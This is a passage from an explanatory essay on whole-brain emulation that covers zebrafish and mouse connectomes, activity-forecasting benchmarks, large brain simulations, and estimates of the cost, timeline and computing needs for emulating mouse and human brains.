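Shiu and colleagues tested a map of one fly's brain against the behaviour of other flies. Researchers can record activity in most of a young zebrafish's brain and then map the wiring of the same animal.

### A brain that microscopes can see into

Six days after fertilisation, a zebrafish larva is a few millimetres long and its brain measures about 0.08 cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the brain has about 100,000 neurons, close to the fly's number. Unlike most of the worm's neurons, the larva's fire spikes, as a mammal's do. The larva is transparent, so a microscope can film neurons deep inside the brain without surgery. It also breathes through its skin until about day 15, so technicians can hold it still in a gel for hours while it is awake and unparalysed. Larvae already hunt, flee from danger and learn.

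To film brain activity, researchers breed fish whose neurons glow when active, as they do with worms. A laser then sweeps a thin sheet of light through the brain while a camera photographs one layer after another. The method is slow. In one large recording, each pass took 0.914 seconds. Some cells in the fish's cerebellum fire about nine times a second, so a single pass blurs roughly eight of their spikes together.

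Ordinary larvae become too dark for this after a week or two. Their brains also keep growing. An adult has about 10 million neurons by day 90, so the number doubles about every 13 days on average. A map of a six-day-old brain therefore soon goes out of date, and an emulation meant to run for months would have to add neurons as well as change its synapses.

The Janelia Research Campus, famous for its work on flies, is now turning to fish. Gerry Rubin, who helped create Janelia and map the fly's brain, told the American broadcaster NPR (Hamilton 2026) that understanding how a whole brain works requires seeing all its neurons firing at once.

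### Forecasting half a minute of activity

Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) turned a recording of this kind into a public forecasting test, *ZAPBench*. They fixed the head of a six-day-old larva in place, left its tail free and showed it moving patterns, flashes and darkness for two hours. Electrical signals from the tail showed how hard the fish was trying to swim, and the scenery moved to match. Software then picked out 71,721 neurons in the recording.

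A model in the test sees either the last 4 frames (about 4 seconds) or the last 256 (about 4 minutes). It must predict the activity of every neuron in each of the next 32 frames, or about 29 seconds. The score for a prediction h frames ahead is the average size of the error, over all neurons n and starting times t:

error(h) = average of | predicted activity<sub>n</sub>(t + h) − recorded activity<sub>n</sub>(t + h) |

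Lueckmann and colleagues compared five kinds of trained model with two methods that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average activity. The other uses the neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same stimulus.

The trained models mostly did better. But with only four seconds of history, they had lost most of their advantage by the end of the half minute, when just 53 of 120 runs beat the lookup. Four minutes of history improved the later predictions, and four of the five kinds of model then scored almost the same. So models given several minutes of a fish's brain activity can forecast it half a minute ahead, the longest forecast the test covers, somewhat better than simple averaging can.

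One of those four models, called Time-Mix, predicts each neuron's activity from its own past activity and ignores all the other neurons. It did about as well as models that could combine information across the brain. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that those models make poor use of the information neurons carry about one another. Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably helps the fish learn and remember. Nobody knows how much better a perfect model could do, because some of the brain's activity is random.

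### Mapping the fish that was filmed

*Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* (Svara et al., 2022) presented the first images of a whole vertebrate brain sharp enough to show synapses. In *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025), Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues imaged another zebrafish larva and found 187,053 cell bodies, at least 116,000 of them neurons, and about 30 million synapses between axons and dendrites. Before slicing this fish, they photographed it alive with many of its excitatory and inhibitory neurons glowing in different colours, then matched the colours to about 41,000 neurons in the electron microscope images. For these neurons, a modeller has direct evidence of whether each one excites or inhibits others, whereas Shiu's fly model had to rely on software that inferred this from electron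 microscope images.

When Petkova and colleagues released the data, the tracing software had not fully reconstructed a single neuron. It had linked a little over 30 per cent of synapses to the cell body on the receiving side, but fewer than 2 per cent to the one on the sending side. If the two links are independent, the software identified both cells for only about six synapses in a thousand. People corrected roughly 1,500 cells, taking 10 minutes to an hour on each. Correcting all 116,000 neurons at that rate would take between 10 and 58 person-years.

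The newest map is Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project with Harvard and Google. It covers about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old larva whose brain activity the team had already filmed. Chen (2026) reports in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* that researchers can now look up both the wiring and the activity of a majority of the neurons. The institutions, the fish's age and the tasks all match ZAPBench, so this appears to be the same animal. If so, the 71,721 filmed neurons are 51 per cent of those on the map, well below the 80 per cent coverage that Zanichelli and colleagues give for larval zebrafish and the 90 per cent they require before calling a model "whole brain".

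Janelia expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years. Meanwhile, it gives laboratories access to successive drafts if they agree to submit no papers before December 2027. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* also mentions the release of a preliminary version. With these data, researchers could give one copy of a forecasting model the fish's real wiring and another copy a shuffled version, then see whether only the real wiring improves the forecasts. This would measure how much a connectome reveals about activity across the whole brain of a single vertebrate.

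Existing fish models are much narrower. For simZFish (2024), Liu and colleagues connected a simple neural network to a simulated body and eyes to reproduce how a larva swims along with moving scenery. They also built a robot that does this in water. In May 2026, the Allen Institute in Seattle reported that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and the fly within three to eight years. The institute did not define "full", and no existing model meets Schons's standard for a faithful emulation.

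### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In a 1979 example quoted by Chen, Francis Crick said neuroscientists should not bother to ask for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the way all its neurons fire. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published something close to this. Its members recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of an awake mouse while it watched videos, then sliced, photographed and traced the same tissue.

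Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in the block, which is 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. The block has about as many neurons as the zebrafish larva but about 18 times as many synapses. It averages some 4,400 synapses per neuron, compared with about 250 in the fish that Petkova and colleagues imaged.

Software found the mouse's synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The edges of the block are a harder problem, because many axons enter it from cells elsewhere in the brain, and proofreading cannot show what those cells were or what made them fire. Anyone modeling the block has to invent this input or estimate it from recordings.

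### Why predicting a brain is not emulating it

Eric Wang, Paul Fahey and colleagues (2025), who worked with MICrONS, trained an artificial neural network on the neural responses of several mice to videos, then adapted it to the MICrONS mouse. Their paper, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, reports that the network also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which were unlike the natural videos used in training. The network's learned description of what each neuron responds to also helped predict that neuron's type and connections.

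Such a network is often called a digital twin. It computes each neuron's response from the video and the mouse's behaviour, but the neurons in the model do not drive one another as they do in the mouse. Suppose a vertical bar makes neurons A and B each fire 20 times a second, and half of B's drive in the mouse comes from A. The model would still compute B's response from the video and the mouse's behaviour, rather than from A's firing.

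| | Living mouse | Predictive network |
|---|---|---|
| B's firing when the mouse sees the bar | 20 a second | 20 a second |
| B's firing when the mouse sees the bar and A is silent | 10 a second | 20 a second |

The network and Time-Mix are both simulations, not emulations. The network matches the mouse only until something disturbs the circuit. Removing A from the network changes nothing else, because B's response in the network never depended on A. This is even clearer with Time-Mix, where deleting 71,720 of the fish's neurons would not change the forecast for the one that remained.

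A network trained on experiments in which researchers silence neurons would get more of these cases right. Researchers would still have to supply examples of each kind of disturbance, whereas an emulation should handle a new kind because its parts affect each other as the brain's do. An accurate predictive network could still help people build an emulation, by suggesting which experiments to run and supplying responses that a model based on wiring ought to reproduce.

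### A whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer

Other modellers begin with cells and connections. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and a Japanese team under Tadashi Yamazaki presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe. It had about 9 million neurons, each represented by a compartment model, and 26 billion synapses. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

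Modellers based this wiring on measurements from many mice, which show what cell types exist, where they lie and how strongly regions connect. Schons explains that the largest piece of rodent brain anyone has imaged finely enough to copy is about a cubic millimetre, so modellers have to make assumptions about the connections. If cells of one type contact 10 per cent of the cells of another, a program can pick the 10 per cent at random. Running it again with different random numbers gives a different cortex with the same statistics, and neither version contains anything a mouse has learned.

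| Model | Neurons | Share of the animal's neurons | Basis of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, rat, 2015 | 31,000 | 0.015% | Where the branches of reconstructed cells would meet |
| Billeh and colleagues, mouse, 2020 | 230,000, of which 52,000 in detail | 0.3% | Connection rules from many experiments |
| Blue Brain, rat, later model | 4.2 million | 2% | Reconstructed cells and wiring rules |
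| Allen Institute and Fugaku, mouse, 2025 | 9 million | 13% | Cell types and connections between regions |

The largest model has about 300 times as many neurons as the one from 2015, but it is no closer to being a copy of an individual. It shows that a detailed model of this size can run, which matters because a model built from a future scan would need similar software. The model could also help researchers study how activity spreads between regions, since average wiring may be good enough for that purpose.

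### What the Blue Brain and Human Brain projects promised

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. In a July 2009 TED talk in Oxford, he said that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project with Markram among its leaders. The project was expected to cost roughly €1 billion over a decade, and its best-known goal was to simulate the whole human brain on a supercomputer.

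Two years later Markram's group published a model of a piece of a young rat's cortex smaller than a third of a cubic millimetre, with 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses. Blue Brain later produced a much larger model, with 4.2 million neurons. Schons describes it as less than 10 per cent of a rat's brain, but by his own figures for rodents it is about 2 per cent. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and left behind brain atlases, software and a shared research platform called EBRAINS. It had not produced a simulation that behaved like a human brain.

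The project was in trouble long before then. In July 2014 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter, which hundreds of their colleagues later signed. They objected that the project was too narrow and lacked independent oversight, and that its leaders had dropped much of the research on thought and behaviour from its core. Many critics also thought it was too early for a simulation on this scale, because nobody knew enough about how neurons connect or which details mattered. A mediation committee accepted much of the criticism in 2015. The project then changed its leadership and put more effort into tools for other researchers.

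Schons writes that several of Blue Brain's goals "proved harder to reach than expected". That understates the failure of the 2009 forecast, which was wrong about the human brain and would have been wrong about a mouse's. Measured by neuron count alone, the forecast was only five years late, because a team at Fudan University ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain in 2024. But that team also had to guess the wiring, because the biological data had not grown as Markram needed, although computing power roughly had.

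Blue Brain dealt with the shortage by measuring a sample of cells, finding the rules by which they connect, and using a program to fill in the rest. This was a reasonable approach for modelling a typical piece of cortex, and modellers can now check such rules against the half a billion real synapses in the MICrONS map. But the approach could never have reproduced a particular person's memories, however good the rules were.

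According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now record several thousand, while microscopes can film about a million in a mouse's cortex. Software now traces neurons with far fewer errors. These advances address part of the critics' complaint but do not establish which details matter in a model.

### What would count as an emulated mouse

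Better versions of the Fugaku model might one day behave and learn like mice in general, which is level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. They could not reach level 5, the emulation of an individual, unless their wiring were copied from a particular mouse.

| What an individual emulation needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| The wiring of one mouse's whole brain | A map of 0.2% of a brain, with projects under way to reach 2 to 3% |
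| The molecules that set how each synapse and cell behaves | Samples from many animals, and no whole-brain map |
| Rules for learning, including synapses that form and disappear | Rules tested mainly in isolated tissue |
| Interacting chemical signals, such as dopamine and hormones | Largely missing from brain models |
| A body that the brain model controls | Virtual rodents that trained artificial networks control |

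Recordings could not fill the gaps in this list. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that following every neuron in a mouse would take 14 billion measurements a second. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second yields 20 million, 700 times too few. In his guide, Schons doubts that anyone will record a whole mouse brain before late this century, if ever. The scan would therefore have to supply nearly everything, even if mapping a mouse's brain becomes as cheap as he expects.

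Researchers would also have to show that they had copied a particular mouse and not just a typical one. A stricter version of the blind test for flies could use ten genetically identical mice that had each learned a different route through the same maze. Each emulation should take the route its own mouse learned, and its everyday habits should match that mouse's more closely than those of the other nine.

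## Scanning a mammal's brain, and when a human emulation is expected

To emulate a particular mouse, researchers would need to map its whole brain, which has about 500 times the volume of the block that MICrONS mapped. No laboratory has yet imaged a whole mammal's brain finely enough to trace its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest piece of human brain imaged this finely at roughly one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Software identified about 16,000 cells in that piece, and people have fully proofread 104 of its neurons.

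### Why the scan has to be destructive

No known method gets this much detail from a living brain. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can make out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and synapses are far smaller than cells. Magnetic scanners reach the whole brain but are still far too coarse.

A Stanford project illustrates the limits of the best whole-brain methods, because neither of its two instruments can pick out individual neurons. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists the instruments as a powerful MRI scanner that tracks blood flow and oxygen, and sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields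 from outside the head.

According to The Brighter Side of News, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues expect models of living people to combine detailed maps of small tissue samples, statistics on cell types and wiring, and MRI scans of the individual. Such a model would have the person's large-scale anatomy but typical connections instead of their own. Technicians have to take the brain apart to copy its actual connections.

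### Preserving the brain

Brain tissue begins to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply, so technicians fix it with chemicals such as formaldehyde, which bind neighbouring proteins together. Fixation preserves the shapes of cells and synapses and keeps most proteins in place, but voltages disappear, ions drift, and many small molecules wash out. A scan could not recover what somebody was thinking at the moment of death, but it might capture long-term memories if the brain stores them in its structure.

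Large brains are harder to preserve with chemicals. When a fixative soaks in from the surface, the time it needs grows with the square of the distance. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so it is about 13 times as wide and would take about 180 times as long to soak. Its centre would decay before the fixative reached it. Pumping the fixative through the blood vessels avoids this because they reach every part of the brain, but a blocked vessel can leave a patch of tissue unpreserved.

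Once the tissue is fixed, laboratories can take as long as they need to cut and image it. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues consider mapping a mammal's brain difficult but not physically out of reach, as recording all its activity seems to be. In principle, somebody could preserve a brain decades before anyone could scan it, but the fixative might not keep every molecule that modellers later need.

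### Cutting the brain into slices

For electron microscopy, technicians soak the fixed tissue in heavy metals, which collect in cell membranes and make them visible in the image. They embed the tissue in hard resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. At 40 nanometres a slice, a one-millimetre cube becomes 25,000 slices. The microscope sweeps an electron beam over each slice to produce a greyscale image.

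The images show the thinnest fibres and individual synapses but very little chemistry. They also take a long time to collect, even though the newest microscopes use 91 beams at once. The Allen Institute planned to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two of these microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would require 40 to 50. Scaling up the Allen Institute's plan by volume gives closer to 100, so they seem to assume that each microscope will image about twice as much tissue.

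### Swelling the brain instead

Light microscopes are cheaper, but they cannot separate objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, and many structures in the brain are 10 or 20 times smaller than that. Expansion microscopy solves the problem by making the tissue bigger:

1. Technicians soak fixed tissue in a liquid that sets into a gel and attaches to the proteins.
2. They soften the tissue so that it no longer resists stretching.
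3. They add water, and the gel swells, carrying the proteins apart while roughly preserving their arrangement. A second gel can enlarge the tissue further.
4. They add antibodies, each of which sticks to one kind of protein and carries a fluorescent dye.
5. A light microscope photographs the block layer by layer. Technicians can then wash out the antibodies and repeat the staining for other proteins.

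The effective resolution is the microscope's ordinary resolution divided by the expansion factor. One version of expansion microscopy, LICONN, expands tissue about sixteen-fold in each direction and can resolve details of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 nanometres in depth. That was enough to reconstruct about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. This resolution leaves little margin, since the finest fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide.

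Light microscopy's great advantage is that it can show labelled proteins in colour. Another team has used repeated staining to show more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain, and proteins shown this way could include the receptors that electron microscopes miss. But each protein needs an antibody that recognises it, and each round of staining adds another round of imaging. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels.

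X-ray microscopes may eventually offer a third route, because they can image much thicker pieces of tissue. Researchers have used X-rays to resolve single synapses in frozen, specially prepared samples, but they have imaged whole brains only at the level of cells.

### Tracing the neurons

Tracing software can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge parts of different neurons into one. Schons writes that correcting the tracing of a fly neuron takes a person 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

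Google Research's PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, according to Schons. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so that it learned how real neurons branch and curve. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting neuron looks.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its PRISM method, which uses harmless viruses to deliver genes for 18 different proteins. Each neuron makes its own combination of proteins, which repeated staining reveals as a barcode. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000, combinations. A mouse has far more neurons than that, but software mainly has to distinguish a neuron from its neighbours. If part of a fibre is missing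 from the images, the barcode can show which fragments belong together, even when they are hundreds of micrometres apart. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour.

Only living neurons can make the proteins, so the viruses have to enter the brain before death. This is straightforward in a laboratory mouse, but a person would need gene therapy that reached nearly every neuron, and an already preserved brain could not receive it. A method that makes the mouse connectome affordable may therefore not work in humans.

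### What a mouse connectome would cost

Schons's essay for Asimov Press gives two estimates that differ by a factor of 70 to 200. The first comes from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the second is Schons's own.

| | Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Schons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | Part of the total |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | Part of the total, almost fully automated |
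| Total | $7–21 billion | About $100 million |
| Average cost per neuron | About $100–300 | About $1.40 |
| Time | Up to 17 years | About 5 years |

The Wellcome estimate assumed 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, with people checking the tracing. Its proofreading cost is plausible for work done mostly by hand. Schons puts proofreading at about $1,000 for a rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a mouse's 70 million neurons. But about 52 million of those are in the cerebellum, and most of them are tiny. If the cerebellar neurons cost almost nothing to check, the other 18 million would cost $18 billion, which is within Wellcome's range.

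PATHFINDER alone does not bring the total down to $100 million, because an 80-fold reduction in Wellcome's proofreading costs still leaves about $90 million to $260 million before any imaging. Barcodes or better software would have to remove much of the remaining proofreading cost. Imaging also has to become cheaper, because Wellcome's imaging budget is two to three times Schons's total. Expansion microscopy could lower that cost. At LICONN's speed, about 75 light microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years, and they would cost about $22 million at $300,000 each.

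Schons also assumes that methods from separate experiments will work together on a whole brain. PRISM expanded tissue five-fold, while LICONN expanded it sixteen-fold and used no barcodes. A mouse brain is about 50,000 times as large as the block in the PRISM test. His five-year schedule matches the time Wellcome allowed for imaging alone, so tracing would have to proceed as fast as the imaging.

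Existing projects suggest a price between the two estimates. A Harvard-led team planned to use electron microscopes to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, and to proofread the results, for $33 million. At that price per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.65 billion. Schons writes later in the essay that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions, and the summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists it among projects costing at least $100 million. The low hundreds of millions is more believable, but even that depends on nearly automatic proofreading.

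### From a mouse to a human

Imaging work grows with volume, so a human brain would take about 2,400 times as long as a mouse brain on the same machines. Imaging a mouse brain with Wellcome's 20 electron microscopes for five years takes 100 microscope-years, so a human brain would take 240,000. If the mouse brain took four years instead, the human brain would take 192,000 microscope-years.

LICONN imaged its block in 6.5 hours. A microscope that did this all year would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres:

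1,200,000 mm³ / 1.35 mm³ a year ≈ 890,000 microscope-years

Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million image points a second, compared with LICONN's 17 million. If it could reach that speed on tissue prepared like LICONN's, the total imaging time would fall 56-fold to about 16,000 microscope-years. This figure is the basis for the 16,000 microscopes in the schedule for completing an emulation after advanced AI.

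The table spreads each scan over four years and counts only the price of the microscopes.

| Method | Microscope-years | Microscopes needed | Assumed price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 240,000 | 60,000 | $2 million | $120 billion |
| Expansion, at LICONN's speed | 890,000 | 220,000 | $300,000 | $67 billion |
| Expansion, at ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 | 4,000 | $175,000–250,000 | $0.7–1 billion |

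Suitable electron microscopes cost $0.5 million to $10 million, so the first total could be several times lower or higher. Scaling Wellcome's imaging budget by volume gives $480 billion to $720 billion. The scan in the cheapest row would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion if it had to finish in one year, because it would need all 16,000 microscopes at once.

ExA-SPIM's effective resolution is now about 250 nanometres across the image, which is about 12 times too coarse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its developers are working on a lens that would reach 50 to 150 nanometres when combined with greater tissue expansion, but that is still coarser than LICONN's 20. If each block needed five rounds of staining and imaging, the microscope costs in the bottom row would rise to about $4–5 billion.

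Handling the tissue or storing the images may cost more than the microscopes. Technicians would have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. At an hour and a half per block, that would occupy about 1,000 people for a year. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the images to fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or billions of terabytes. Software has compressed electron microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. If it compressed these images as much, storage at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $4 billion to $5 billion a year.

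Cutting the brain into blocks makes tracing harder too. An axon five centimetres long crosses at least 50 boundaries between blocks. If software rejoined it correctly 99 per cent of the time at each boundary, only about 60 per cent of such axons would be traced correctly from end to end. At 99.9 per cent, about 95 per cent would be. Barcodes would help, but a human brain might not have any.

Proofreading a whole human brain by hand is not feasible. Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If each of those hours still involves a person, a human brain would take 18 billion hours of work and cost about $450 billion at $25 an hour. Assuming proofreading becomes basically automatic, Schons estimates in Asimov Press that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. He multiplies the mouse's cost by 1,000, roughly the ratio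 of neurons. But imaging and storage depend on volume, and multiplying by 2,400, the ratio of volumes, would give $240 billion.

### Dates for a human emulation

Published dates refer to quite different achievements. The levels in this table are those on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder of success.

| Forecast | Date | What would exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 2033 or 2068, depending on the trend in computing | Affordable computing for a human brain built from compartment models, which is not itself a success level |
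| Markram, 2009 | By 2019 | A model human brain, at no stated level |
| Hanson, 2016 | Within about a century | An em that can do a human job, level 6a |
| Schons, 2026 | 2029 to 2034 | A fly or young fish, level 4 |
| Schons, 2026 | The 2030s, or ten years later | A mouse, level 4 |
| Schons, 2026 | The late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic human, level 4 |

Schons does not use the ladder, but level 4 fits his description best. He says any emulation must include plasticity, so he is forecasting a brain that can learn. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and to have no particular person's memories or personality. A human emulation of this kind would fall short of level 5 and would not start with the skills of a trained lawyer or plumber. Somebody would have to teach it, so employers would lose one of the main advantages of copying an expert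 in Hanson's scenario.

He calls his dates optimistic, and the mouse and human dates depend on funding and on success with a smaller animal first. He budgets about $1 billion for the mouse and tens of billions for the human, but says either could cost ten times as much. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. At that rate, a $20 billion human project would use 40 years of funding for the whole field.

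Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule dramatically. AI can speed up tracing and analysis, but he expects dozens of steps to depend on one another, and many are limited by the speed of the chemistry. This is a good reason to expect some delay after advanced AI arrives, but a weaker reason to expect a delay of decades, because much of his schedule is raising money, training specialists and developing instruments, which capable AI could speed up.

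The human budget is also lower than the $100 billion he gives for the connectome alone at current equipment prices, so he must expect costs to keep falling. To map 86 billion neurons for $20 billion, laboratories would have to cut the cost to about 23 cents per neuron. That cost fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome in 1986 to about $100 in recent fish projects, halving roughly every five years. Starting from Wellcome's estimate of about $200 per mouse neuron in 2023, the cost would reach 23 cents around 2075 at the same pace. If somebody maps a mouse brain for $100 million by 2031, at $1.40 per neuron, it would reach 23 cents around 2045.

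The price of the first mouse connectome will therefore be a useful test of Schons's date for humans. It would not settle the question, because the rules by which synapses learn could still be unknown when the map is finished, and there is no record of falling costs from which to predict when they will be found.

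## How fast an emulated person could run, and at what cost

Once researchers have a scan and the rules for simulating it, an em's speed and cost depend on the computer running it. A neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond, while a chip completes a step in less than a nanosecond. An em that ran a million times faster than a person would live through a year in about half a minute.

Hanson used a much lower figure in 1994. He imagined an em in a robot body 7 millimetres tall, roughly 1/260 of a person's height. It could move its limbs about 260 times as fast as a human body, and he gave the em a brain fast enough to keep up. The figure therefore comes from the body's size and is not a limit on how fast an em could think. Hanson assumed that a brain model needs 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second at human speed, so this one would need 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup>. He gave it 16 watts of power and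 a molecular computer of a kind nobody has built. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 trillion ordinary calculations per second on up to 700 watts. Hanson's computer would do about 170,000 times as much per watt.

The typical em in Hanson's *The Age of Em* runs at 1,000 times human speed. He expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed from about a millionth to a million times human speed, so an hour of an em's experience would cost the same anywhere in that range.

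Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, an em would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. Its ideas would be no better than those the original person could have had in three years.

All the neurons in a brain work at once, but a chip running part of an emulation has to work through millions of neurons before any of them can move on to the next moment. This makes comparing the speed of neurons and chips misleading. The time each step takes depends on how much calculation each neuron and synapse needs.

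### Computing needs at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing power a human emulation needs by multiplying the number of parts by the calculations per part at each time step, and by the number of steps per second.

| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population | 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.05 petabytes |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8 petabytes |
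| 5. Electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 petabytes |
| 6. Metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,000 petabytes |
| 10. Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 310 billion petabytes |

The figure for spiking networks looks ten times too low. The roadmap assumes 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 calculations each and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second. The figure for electrophysiology may be ten times too high, because the roadmap assumes 1,000 calculations per millisecond for each compartment but seems to count them ten times. Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers "quite debatable" and note that a tenfold error would shift their dates by only about five years.

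The more detailed scenario from Zanichelli and colleagues falls between the two levels. It divides each neuron into five compartments and gives each synapse a supply that runs down and refills. With 10,000 steps per second, the sum is:

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million = 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>
170 trillion synapses × 80,000 = 1.36 × 10<sup>19</sup>
Total ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second

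This is about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology, mainly because the roadmap assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron. The scenario also leaves out plasticity, which would roughly double the computation.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for Open Philanthropy is far lower, at around 10<sup>15</sup>. He estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain's abilities with the right software, not how much it would take to copy a brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts published estimates of the brain's computing at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, and warns that a computer of that size would not necessarily reproduce a mind. An emulation needs more computing because its builders do not know which brain activity they could leave out.

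### The largest simulations so far

Until 2024, the largest simulations covered only parts of a brain. *CORTEX* (2024) lists an IBM model of a cat-sized circuit with 1.6 billion neurons and a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion. Two teams have since run networks with as many neurons as a whole human brain. The table compares these networks with the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

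| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion point neurons | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 times slower than real time |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million compartment models | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 32 times slower |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion point neurons | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not published |

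The Fudan team estimated its model's wiring from brain scans that show regions and bundles of fibres but no individual cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's neurons had an average of 1,000 inputs each in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum and brainstem. The team then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a person's scans during a visual task. The final correlation across the cortex was 0.75, which is weak evidence for the model because the team had tuned it to match.

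*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run to date. The run used most of LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026 (Maruccia, 2026, *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*). The main calculation took about 2,900 seconds. Feng and colleagues do not say how many seconds of brain activity this covered, so readers cannot compare its speed with real time.

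The synapses in CerebroSim never change, because Feng and colleagues thought biologists did not know enough to set the rules of plasticity across a whole brain. They drew the strengths and delays of the connections at random, within limits set by brain scans. The program can therefore save memory by storing the starting number for a random number generator and regenerating each synapse when it is needed. In a test on under 1 per cent of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. An em could not use this method, because a real person's connections come from genes and a lifetime of experience, and no short formula can regenerate them.

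The mouse model is more detailed and suggests a much larger computing need. It performed an estimated 7.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second while running 32 times slower than real time. If the need grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human cortex simulated in real time at the same level of detail would require about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> calculations per second, and a whole brain about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. These figures are 30 to 160 times higher than those in the 2025 scenario, probably because the mouse model divides its neurons more finely.

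Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time, but no simulation near human scale has shown that speed yet. Slow models are also harder to improve. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* notes that large spiking models are poorly suited to fitting a particular person, because researchers must rerun the model for each new choice of settings.

### The cost of an hour

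An emulation that needs 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second would need about 209,000 H100 chips. The LineShine computer reached 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second on a standard benchmark, so in theory the emulation would take six or seven such machines.

Better programming would remove most of this work. Many neurons fire only a few times a second, so nothing arrives at a given synapse in nearly all of the 10,000 steps. A program can skip the synapse until a spike reaches it, then calculate in one go how far it has recovered since the last one. If neurons fire once a second on average, this reduces the work for each synapse from 80,000 calculations per second to about 100. The neurons still need updating at every step, so the total falls only about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Sending spikes between thousands of chips would offset part of the saving.

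Memory determines how many chips an em needs. The computer has to store each synapse's strength, target and recent history even when the synapse is idle. Together with the extra data needed for learning, this takes up roughly 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and costs about $2 an hour to rent.

| Version | Memory | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to learn, with the weakest synapses removed | 1.6 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
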